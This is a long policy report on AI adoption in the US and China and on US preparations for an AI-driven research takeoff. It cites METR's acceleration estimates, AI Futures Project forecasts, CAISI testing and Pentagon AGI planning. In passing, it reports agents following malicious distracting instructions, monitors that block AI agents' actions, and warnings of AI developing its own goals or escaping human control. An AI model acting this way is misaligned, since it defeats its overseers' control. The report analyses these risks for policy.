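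The construction programme also uses federal land. The Energy Department identified 16 possible sites for data centres in April 2025 and later selected four. The agency that manages nuclear weapons facilities has chosen a company to negotiate a lease for a data centre with its own power supply in South Carolina, though the Wilson Center points out that this is not a final lease. State technology chiefs are helping communities deal with proposed data centres while trying to get their own agencies to use AI, according to *How state CIOs are impacting the data center conversation* (Levinson, 2026).

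The Energy Department's PermitAI project, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, is building tools that search old environmental reviews and help staff with new ones. If the tools work, they could help permit offices approve power lines faster, including lines to data centres. But the tools cannot resolve lawsuits or local opposition.

### Security in industrial control systems

An AI mistake in a water plant can make people ill, while one in a meeting summary is only annoying. State technology chiefs already worry about connecting critical infrastructure to the internet and about smaller jurisdictions that have fewer resources to protect it, according to StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (2026). AI can add to the danger if it needs a new connection to the control system.

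In December 2025, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and several allied agencies published guidance on AI in *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. Under its four principles, operators should understand the risks of AI, decide whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and fail-safes.

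If a town wanted a model to recommend how much chlorine to add to its water, a plant following the guidance would send sensor readings out to the model without giving the model's supplier permanent access to the control network. An operator would review the recommendation, and controls independent of the model would block a dangerous dose. Staff would also keep practising running the plant without the model, so that they could switch it off in an emergency. The guidance strongly advises against letting large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, make safety decisions.

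The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, a public corporation created by New York State, has tested AI on the subway in a way that fits this advice. Between September 2024 and January 2025, it worked with Google to fit smartphones to cars on the A line. The phones recorded sound and vibration, a model flagged places where the track might be defective, and inspectors checked those places. The authority reported that the system identified 92% of the defect locations its inspectors had found. The phones had no control over the trains, so the model could do little direct harm. Its usefulness depends partly on how often it also flagged track without defects, since each false alarm sends an inspector into a tunnel unnecessarily.

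Following the free guidance costs money. A large transit authority can pay engineers to separate its networks and test a model for months, while a small water company may have one person looking after all its computers. According to Quinlan, the state technology chiefs' top request to Congress is to restore the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, the main federal grant for this kind of work.

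## Does China spread AI better?

The US government has few ways to make a power company or a state agency use AI. In China, the government owns the main power companies, and the Communist Party chooses the officials who run the provinces. The Chinese government has also published a plan for AI use with dates and percentages, so Americans who want a strategy for spreading AI often treat China as the model. Klaassen and McDonald (2026) write in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI. They cite 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction, and 260 hospitals that use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

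Some of the popular evidence is weaker than it looks. Klaassen and McDonald also report that virtual doctors at Tsinghua University's "Agent Hospital" treat thousands of patients a day with 93% accuracy. In the original experiment, the patients were AI agents too, and the 93% was a score on medical exam questions. Hospitals in Beijing have since begun using related tools, but that score doesn't measure how their patients fare.

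### The AI Plus plan

The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued the plan known as AI Plus in August 2025. It covers six fields:

- Science and technology, including AI models for research and shared scientific datasets
- Industry, from product design and factory production to farm machinery
- Consumption, such as AI phones, connected cars and home robots
- People's livelihoods, meaning work, education, health care and care for the old
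- Governance, including city management, government services and public security
- Global cooperation, mainly open-source models and help for developing countries

The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It wants China to have "fully entered" a smart economy and society by 2035. According to Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative*, Beijing hopes that AI will keep the economy growing as the workforce shrinks.

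The plan does not specify what the 70% is a percentage of. Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* reads it as over 70% of people using such products. Others read it as a share of the economy. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), for example, describes a goal of integrating AI "across 90% of the economy". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, asked several people what it meant, some of them Chinese specialists in law or policy, and got different answers. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, he concludes that nobody could measure the target even if the wording were clear.

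Suppose a valve factory has 200 workers who all own new phones with an AI assistant, but its production line uses no AI. The factory would help China reach 70% if the figure counts people or devices, but not if it counts businesses that have changed how they work. People replace their phones every few years anyway, so China could meet a device target without any factory reorganising.

### How an instruction reaches a power company

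Sheehan describes Chinese technology plans as "call-and-response". The leadership signals that a technology matters, and officials, companies and investors look for ways to act on it. Local officials who respond can expect better appraisals and faster promotion. After an earlier national AI plan in 2017, a district police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people, and a development zone in Nanjing announced an AI investment fund of 8 billion yuan.

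The National Development and Reform Commission, the national planning agency, coordinates AI Plus, and ministries write plans for their own sectors. The industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other bodies published one for factories, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). Its targets for 2027 are much easier to count: 1,000 industrial AI agents, 500 typical uses, 100 industrial datasets and 1,000 companies for others to copy. The ministry also plans to send teams of experts to industrial parks, and it encourages local governments to give firms vouchers for compute and AI models. With a voucher, the valve factory could have its city pay part of the bill for training an inspection model.

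China's central government pushes state-owned enterprises more directly. Its State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) oversees about 100 large companies owned by the central government. In February 2026 SASAC's chairman told them to "raise their political stance" and turn research into industrial products, according to the state newspaper China Daily. SASAC also told them to choose uses of AI that serve their main business and to invest more in computing power, the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) reported. The companies have reason to comply, because the party or the government appoints their leaders and SASAC appraises their performance. According to China Daily, SASAC tailors 76% of the annual indicators to the individual company, so it could give a grid operator an AI goal that a steelmaker does not have.

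State Grid, the larger of China's two main grid operators, delivers electricity to more than a billion people. It plans to invest up to 4 trillion yuan (more than $550 billion) in fixed assets from 2026 to 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years, according to the IEA's *15th Five-Year Plan for Power Grid Development* (2026). Most of the money will go to ordinary grid equipment, but State Grid can add sensors and software while it rebuilds so much of its network, which is cheaper than fitting them later.

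Both SASAC and the planning and energy agencies, which issued their own document on AI in energy, instruct State Grid to use AI. The company had already released Guangming, a large AI model for the power industry, in December 2024, before either the energy document or AI Plus. Inspecting power lines is a typical use for AI at a grid company. A drone photographs the pylons, a model flags possible cracked insulators or missing bolts, an engineer checks them, and a crew makes the repair. The company saves money only if it then sends out fewer foot patrols or finds faults before they cause a power cut.

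There is little independent evidence of the results. Klaassen and McDonald write that AI has cut power outages in China from ten hours to three seconds, but they do not say which power lines this covers. The two numbers probably describe different things, since software can reroute power around a fault in seconds while a crew may need hours to repair it. To judge the programme, an outsider would need to compare the minutes of lost power per customer on similar lines with and without AI.

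As evidence, SASAC says that the central enterprises have developed more than 1,000 AI "application scenarios" (Zhong, 2026, *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push*). That is only about ten per company, and the count has the same weakness as Washington's inventories of AI use cases. Sheehan cites an assessment that called state enterprises' and local governments' adoption of DeepSeek's models in early 2025 "shallow, narrow, and slow".

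### Why the surveys disagree

Surveys by the software company SAS (July 2024), the consultancy McKinsey (March 2025) and Microsoft (November 2025) compare AI use in the United States and China, and each gives a different ranking. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reviews all three and concludes that China may have no overall advantage in spreading AI.

| Survey | What it counted | China | United States |
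|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Organisations "using GenAI" | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey | People who regularly use AI for work | 56% | 57% |
| McKinsey | People who use it for work but not privately | 25% | 15% |
| Microsoft | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Microsoft | The same, in numbers of people | 150.4 million | 57.9 million |

McKinsey's figures are for "Greater China" and North America.

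SAS asked decision makers about their organisations, so they could answer yes even if the organisation was only trying out one chatbot. The United States was slightly ahead when SAS asked about full implementation. Chinese organisations may start more trials than American ones but take fewer to full implementation, or managers in the two countries may answer such questions differently.

McKinsey found nearly equal shares of respondents using AI for work in Greater China and North America, but the regions differ in how many also use it privately. The 56% in Greater China consists of 25% who use AI only for work and 31% who also use it privately. In North America the split is 15% and 42%. The same survey can therefore be cited to show a Chinese lead in work-only use or an American lead in combined work and private use.

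Microsoft's figures are so much lower because they cover ordinary people as well as office workers and managers. Microsoft estimates AI use from data that its own products collect, and corrects for countries where fewer people have those products. It may miss a lot of what Chinese people do with Chinese phone apps, so the true gap could be smaller. China also has far more people, so it leads in total users even on Microsoft's estimate. Total users matter to a company that wants customers or data, while the share of people who use AI matters more for output per worker.

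Newer figures have not settled the question. Microsoft put the American share at 31.3% in early 2026, only 21st of 147 countries (Culbreth, 2026, *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*). China would have had to double its share within a few months to catch up. VandeHei reports that in September 2026, five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were Chinese. That shows how well Chinese models sell to developers around the world, but it is weak evidence of use inside China. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service partly on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and surveys would count this as American adoption.

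China's lead looks most solid in factories, where its robots are good evidence that it can install machines quickly on a huge scale but weaker evidence that it uses AI well. In 2024 China had about 2,027,000 industrial robots in operation and the United States had 394,000, according to CSIS. But China also has about 105 million manufacturing workers to America's 13 million, by Klaassen and McDonald's figures, which gives it about 19 robots per thousand workers to America's 30. Klaassen and McDonald say that China has overtaken Germany and Japan in robots per worker, so that ranking must use a much narrower count of Chinese workers. Many industrial robots also repeat fixed movements without any AI.

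American companies have the advantage in cloud computing, which makes it easier to deliver new software to many firms at once. CSIS describes China's cloud adoption as relatively low. On this evidence, China probably leads in putting machines into factories, while the United States probably leads in the share of people who use generative AI. Neither country has shown that it gets more output from AI than the other.

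### The costs of planning by target

If a ministry asks for 1,000 industrial agents, companies may relabel old software to meet the target. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, sees the headline percentages as signals to officials and firms about where to direct their efforts. But she also asks how to judge whether the plan has worked, and suggests that output per worker in each industry would be a better test than the number of robots.

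Local governments, which provide about 80% of China's industrial support according to CSIS, also tend to copy one another by backing the same industries. The resulting competition helped make Chinese electric cars cheap, but the industry's total profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. About 34% of subsidised industries receive support for only one year, which is too short to get many factories through the dip that can follow adoption.

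Two Carnegie researchers doubted AI Plus when it appeared, mainly because of money. Sheehan noted that government revenue had fallen from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, and that private investment in Chinese AI companies had dropped from $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, added that AI is harder to install than the payment and delivery apps that China spread quickly in the 2010s. Fitting a model to a hospital's records and routines may take months or years of paid work.

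These doubts still seem reasonable, though the funding figures are now old and Chinese AI companies have found it easier to raise money on the stock market. The richest cities also have more to spend than the average suggests. The plan may also help at little cost, because its call for more tolerance of failed trials gives officials some protection when they experiment. Sheehan thinks China has spread technology very well over the past 20 years, better than Ding suggests. He still expects the plan itself to make little difference, and says that if China succeeds, it will be because of an economic recovery, easier technology or the persistence of its entrepreneurs.

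### Do China's leaders expect a takeoff?

China's emphasis on everyday uses of AI could mean that its leaders do not expect a takeoff, or that they lack the chips to cause one and are doing what they can with the chips they have. The published plans fit both explanations.

Most analysts in 2025 took the first view. Sheehan pointed out that AI Plus does not attribute its promised changes to AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise finds that Chinese companies talk less about AGI than American ones, apart from a few such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

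The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues instead that Beijing treats spreading AI and developing AGI as two halves of one policy. The city of Beijing backed an institute for general AI in 2020 and published measures in 2023 to explore "new paths toward AGI". Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. But the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", as GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* explains, so some of these policies may concern models much like ChatGPT. The Jamestown Foundation also counts AI Plus as an AGI policy because it promotes AI agents, which is a very loose use of the term. Its evidence shows official support for research on general AI, but gives much less indication of whether anyone in charge expects AI to improve itself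 rapidly.

The best recent analysis of China's interest in AGI is Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 lists exploring paths to AGI separately from developing general-purpose models, so "AGI" can no longer be read as just another name for those models. But the plan's summary does not mention AGI, and Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". She finds that many leading Chinese scientists expect AI to reach human-level intelligence by learning from the physical world through robots. That would be slower than software improving software, because robots have to handle real objects in real time.

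Chinese laboratories are also working on AI that helps develop AI. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The company MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian notes that neither described this as self-improvement. The Shanghai institute presented its work as part of AI Plus, so a policy meant to spread AI can also cover research that could contribute to a takeoff.

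Chinese researchers and officials became more open about self-improving AI in the autumn. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Z.ai, called self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*). In September, VandeHei had written that the regime worried about AI threatening its rule, not about AI escaping human control. Then in mid-November the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop its own goals in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet (reported in jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The article did not call for slowing down. A second *Qiushi* article, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), described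 AI as improving quickly and autonomously, and recommended warning and emergency systems along with room for industry to experiment.

Beijing's actions are better evidence of what it expects from AI than articles in its journals. A government that expected a takeoff soon would probably stop its companies from giving away their best models. In the summer of 2026, Chinese laboratories reported no pressure to stop, although Beijing was reportedly considering export limits on advanced models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. China's leaders now seem to treat a takeoff as a real possibility, but there is little public sign that they have reorganised money, chips or laboratories around it. A secret programme is possible, as Sheehan acknowledges. The view among some Americans that China is sensibly ignoring AGI is out of date, but others who say it is racing to build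 AGI have not shown that.

### What the United States could copy

Many of China's tools do not depend on one-party rule, but others work only because the same party appoints the minister, the mayor and the head of the power company.

| Chinese tool | Closest American version | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Vouchers for compute and models | Federal or state grants to small firms | Legislatures have to fund them |
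| Expert teams and model factories | The existing network of advisers for manufacturers | The White House wants to close it |
| Tolerance of failed trials | Rules that let agencies end a pilot and record why | Officials fear blame for wasted money |
| AI goals for managers | Goals for federal agencies and the armed forces | Private firms answer to their owners |
| Promotion for local officials who follow the plan | None | Voters choose governors and most mayors |

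The Pentagon has already adopted something like China's practice of setting up examples and ordering others to follow them. Its January 2026 AI strategy named seven "pace-setting" projects and gave every military department and command 30 days to identify at least three follow-on projects of its own. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* presents this as a way to spread AI without China's political system. The approach can work in a hierarchy like the armed forces if someone checks whether the follow-on projects are useful.

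China's public trust in AI is harder for the United States to copy. In a 2025 survey, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32% in the United States. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise a government priority, but Klaassen and McDonald also credit two decades in which technology visibly improved daily life. They warn against imitating China's system, which spreads AI quickly partly because it has weak protections for privacy and civil liberties. They instead recommend outside testing and help for displaced workers.

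The power grid shows the limits of federal influence. Most Americans buy electricity from private companies, and state commissions decide which costs those companies may pass on to customers. The federal government could pay for trials of AI to inspect power lines and publish the results, but each commission would still decide whether customers should pay for wider use.

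## What does preparing for takeoff require, and what has been done?

To prepare for a takeoff, a government needs a way to tell whether one has begun, and enough power and planning to respond. During 2026, the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research became much stronger, and the US government acquired some tools for detecting and responding to a takeoff. Most are voluntary or rely on laws Congress wrote for other purposes.

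### The condition for acceleration

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop behind a takeoff into three stages:

1. Better AI does more research work.
2. More research work raises the total research effort, which also depends on compute for experiments.
3. More research effort produces better AI.

The strength of each stage is the number of doublings in its output for each doubling of its input. If doubling the research work doubles the total effort, the second stage has a strength of 1. If the total rises by only 41%, or half a doubling, because chips are scarce, the strength is 0.5. With the number of chips held fixed, progress accelerates only if the product of the three strengths exceeds 1.

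Suppose the first stage has a strength of 1 and the third a strength of 1.5, which is within the range of estimates that Chan and colleagues cite. The second stage then decides the outcome:

| | Strength of second stage | Product | Months taken by successive doublings of software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are no obstacle | 1 | 1.5 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0 |
| Chips are a serious obstacle | 0.5 | 0.75 | 6, 6.7, 7.6, 8.5 |

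The main dispute is about this second stage. If a laboratory's AI agents proposed 1,000 experiments a week but its chips could run only 50, doubling the number of agents would produce 2,000 proposals and still only 50 experiments. The extra agents would help only if they chose more promising experiments to run or reduced the computing power each one needed.

Some economists hold a strong version of this view, that faster growth in research labour makes little difference unless compute also grows faster. Davidson thinks recent events rule that out, because extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress at one company. He still finds it plausible that compute will become the limit a bit later. Some new methods may also work only in very large training runs, which would slow progress if companies could not keep making their runs bigger.

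Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he used to believe, and the third a little stronger. He thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than he did before, but says it "still could go either way". He expects full automation of AI research to make progress two or three times faster even without an intelligence explosion.

### Signs that AI is speeding up research

The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, where they studied internal data and interviewed employees. In November 2026 they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speed-up as small as 1.3 times or as large as 3 times, and they guessed that AI caused about 80% of it.

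The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but that other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other companies do.

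Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redactions. This is unfortunate because experts disagree most about bottlenecks.

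Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". It requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version.

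Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Anthropic reports that its model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

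To get the 26%, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Claude is not an ideal judge of its own contribution, so the rise since February is more informative than the exact level. The 26% is also a poor measure of how much research has sped up. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from tasks that people and AI do together.

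OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company says its staff write code faster and run more experiments, but that overall progress will probably speed up by less. People still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

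### Longer tasks and messier work

METR also measures AI models' *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Another year of this trend would increase the horizon tenfold.

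The trend seems more reliable than the exact time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Models do worse when success is hard to define. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This weakness matters for a takeoff because researchers have to choose problems as well as solve them.

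The writer Ramez Naam makes a broader criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the gap may come from staff giving agents impossible jobs, an objection Naam discusses. But benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, which are less common in real research.

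This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend the METR curve until AI can do a year's work unaided. It is a weaker objection to METR's finding about Anthropic, because AI can speed up research by doing many short tasks. METR also limited that finding to well-specified tasks. Overall, the evidence makes it hard to deny that AI is speeding up AI research, at least at one company, but it is much less certain that the effect will compound.

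### Why the forecasts differ by decades

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. As late as August 2026 its forecasts had barely changed, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. After METR's report the group moved its dates sharply forward, in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The forecasts below assume that nobody deliberately slows development:

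| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Experts polled in April and May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 |
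| Superforecasters polled at the same time | The same | Median of 2047 |

The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events in general. The institute asked both the experts and the superforecasters to assume the milestone would be reached this century.

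Different definitions cannot explain this gap, because the AI Futures Project gives much earlier dates for the harder milestone. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would easily beat good professionals at office work. Some of the gap exists because the institute's panel answered about six months before METR's report. The panel's members may also doubt that AI skilled at AI research would soon be able to do every other job.

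The AI Futures Project used several methods, most of which point to 2027 and the slowest to mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them use METR's findings or Anthropic's own data, so a mistake about Anthropic would affect many of them. The project's forecasting record is also mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The 2027 dates are a serious possibility but should not be treated as the consensus of forecasters.

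### Early access to models

People preparing for a takeoff want the government to know what the leading companies have built before everyone else does. The executive order of 2 June 2026 relies on companies to volunteer access for up to 30 days before release, and disclaims any licensing requirement. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the scheme, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how well it works.

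Thirty days may be enough to find out whether a model can help criminals break into computers, and to warn likely victims. But a period tied to a model's release would give poor warning of a takeoff. Companies have unreleased models that are more capable than their public ones, and according to Mowshowitz, the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when its internal models are included. A company could automate most of its research with a model it never released.

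Regular reports on what happens inside companies would be more useful for this purpose. Anthropic's oversight figures show what such reports might contain. In August, automated monitors blocked about one in every 47,000 actions by its AI agents. Other monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, but only around 50 reach a human reviewer. A government that received these numbers from every leading company could see whether human oversight was keeping up with the amount of work AI does. Anthropic publishes its figures voluntarily and plans to let outside evaluators check them.

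CAISI tests AI models for the government. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test models before release. Its best-known published work is on Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that agents running on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that distracted them from their task. That finding helps an agency choose a supplier, but it doesn't warn the government of a takeoff at an AI company in California.

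CAISI's legal position is weak. The Commerce Department set it up without an act of Congress, so a later secretary could close it or change its purpose unless Congress wrote it into law. Its agreements with companies are voluntary. Money is probably a smaller obstacle than access. METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. Even CAISI's current $11 million budget could pay for a similar study, but CAISI would need the company's permission to run one.

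It would also need people who could understand what they saw. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, lists CAISI among the offices that would benefit most from more expertise. Federal salaries are lower than those at AI companies. Marsh suggests borrowing specialists from universities and nonprofits, which would keep paying most of their wages, and creating a reserve corps the government could call on in an emergency.

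### The power to stop a release

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is, in practice, a licensing system.

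The episode showed that the government can quickly take a leading model off the market, which is a form of preparation whether or not the decision was right. But it may also have made the voluntary scheme less attractive to companies, since they now have reason to fear that officials will block a model they are shown early.

Export controls are also poorly suited to controlling a takeoff. Congress wrote them to govern what foreigners can obtain, and they work best on products that companies sell. It is less clear how the government could use them to stop a company from using a model for its own research. An emergency law written for this purpose could specify what evidence justifies intervention, who decides, how long an order lasts and how a company can appeal. It could also cover models that are not for sale. The law could still be abused, but companies and courts would know the rules.

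### Security and military use

Theft of AI models and methods matters more if a takeoff is close, because a thief could start from the same point as the leader. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the methods used to train a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. The strongest protection people in the field discuss is a data centre that can withstand attacks by a foreign state. Marsh says such a data centre would greatly reduce the risk of theft, but lists it among the policies that deserve less confidence.

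NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*, Institute for Law & AI). Officials who use the best models may notice sooner when AI improves. But this part of the memorandum is mainly about adopting AI and does little to prepare for losing control of AI or having it stolen.

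The annual defense act for 2026 goes further on security. Section 1513, as Basumallik and colleagues describe it, requires the Pentagon to develop security requirements for its AI contractors, covering dangers such as disloyal employees and tampering with training data. The Pentagon must weigh these requirements against the downside of slowing AI down. It seems likely to favor speed, since it wrote in its January 2026 strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making an AI system's goals match those its developers intend.

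Section 1533 requires a common method for assessing the military's AI models, with assessments of its major systems due by January 2028. If METR's trend held, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold between the act's passage and that deadline. A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year and it is no longer in research. A very powerful model used by a team of 30 could therefore fall outside the requirement.

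### The Pentagon's AGI committee

Section 1535 of the same act is the clearest order from Congress to plan for AGI. It required the defense secretary to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services are members. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text. The committee's duties include:

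- writing a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI
- analysing the technologies that might lead to AGI
- assessing whether adversaries are pursuing it, and how to defend against their use of it
- working out how commanders could override advanced AI
- estimating the money, people and infrastructure the Pentagon would need

The section does not define AGI, so the committee could interpret its task broadly or decide that AGI is too distant to need much work. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* relied on a definition from IBM to explain the bill.

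As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed or had met, though the law does not require an announcement of either. Senator Jim Banks had asked in March for a briefing on the Pentagon's plans for it. The committee must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified version for the public. It has no staff or budget of its own, so its busy members may hand the work to subordinates who have less power to settle disagreements.

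A good report could still be valuable, because senior officers would have to say what they would do with systems that do not yet exist. But the committee expires on 31 December 2027, around the time the Pentagon would need it most if the AI Futures Project is right.

### Where the Genesis Mission belongs

The Genesis Mission sounds more like takeoff preparation than any other government program. The order that launched it compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models on the data, and use AI agents to test ideas and automate research. The mission's priority fields include nuclear fusion, critical materials, biotechnology and semiconductors.

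Suppose a laboratory wants an alloy that can survive inside a fusion reactor. An AI model might propose 10,000 candidates, simulations might narrow them to 20, and robots might make and test those. To get a better alloy faster this way, the laboratory would have to reorganise its data, equipment and staff around the model, as a factory would.

The Genesis Mission is therefore mostly a diffusion programme for scientists. It contributes to a takeoff indirectly. Its semiconductor research could produce better chips, although factories would need years to make them, and the laboratories may learn techniques that also help AI companies. None of this gives the government a way to find out how quickly those companies are automating their own research, or to intervene.

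The best counterargument is that the Genesis Mission builds up equipment and expertise that the government could use in a crisis. National laboratories have supercomputers and staff with security clearances, and they could test dangerous models or work on alignment. To use them this way, the government would have to plan for it by setting aside computing time, training the teams and arranging access to companies' models. Without such plans, the mission is useful for science but provides only a reserve of resources for a takeoff.

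### Plans A to D

People who expect a takeoff disagree about what the government should prepare to do. The AI Futures Project sorts the possibilities into four plans, which Marsh describes:

| Plan | Who is in charge | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Several governments, chiefly the United States and China | Agree to slow the takeoff, and check that the others comply |
| B | The US government, without a strong international agreement | Build a lead of at least a year, then spend it on making AI safe; sabotage uncooperative projects |
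| C | One or more fairly cautious companies | Gather compute and get ahead, then use the lead to work on alignment |
| D | Companies racing one another | Build superintelligence as fast as possible, while a few employees work on the risks |

Marsh ranks the plans in this order, with A far ahead of B, but expects C or D to happen and considers A the least likely. In Plan B, the United States has no safe way to end the race. It could try to impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems it does not fully understand. China might anticipate either move and escalate, possibly to war. The two countries could still make a deal later, but they would trust each other less by then and have many more chips to account for. Plan B would also concentrate power, because leaders could claim that secrecy and exclusive access to the best models were necessary to win.

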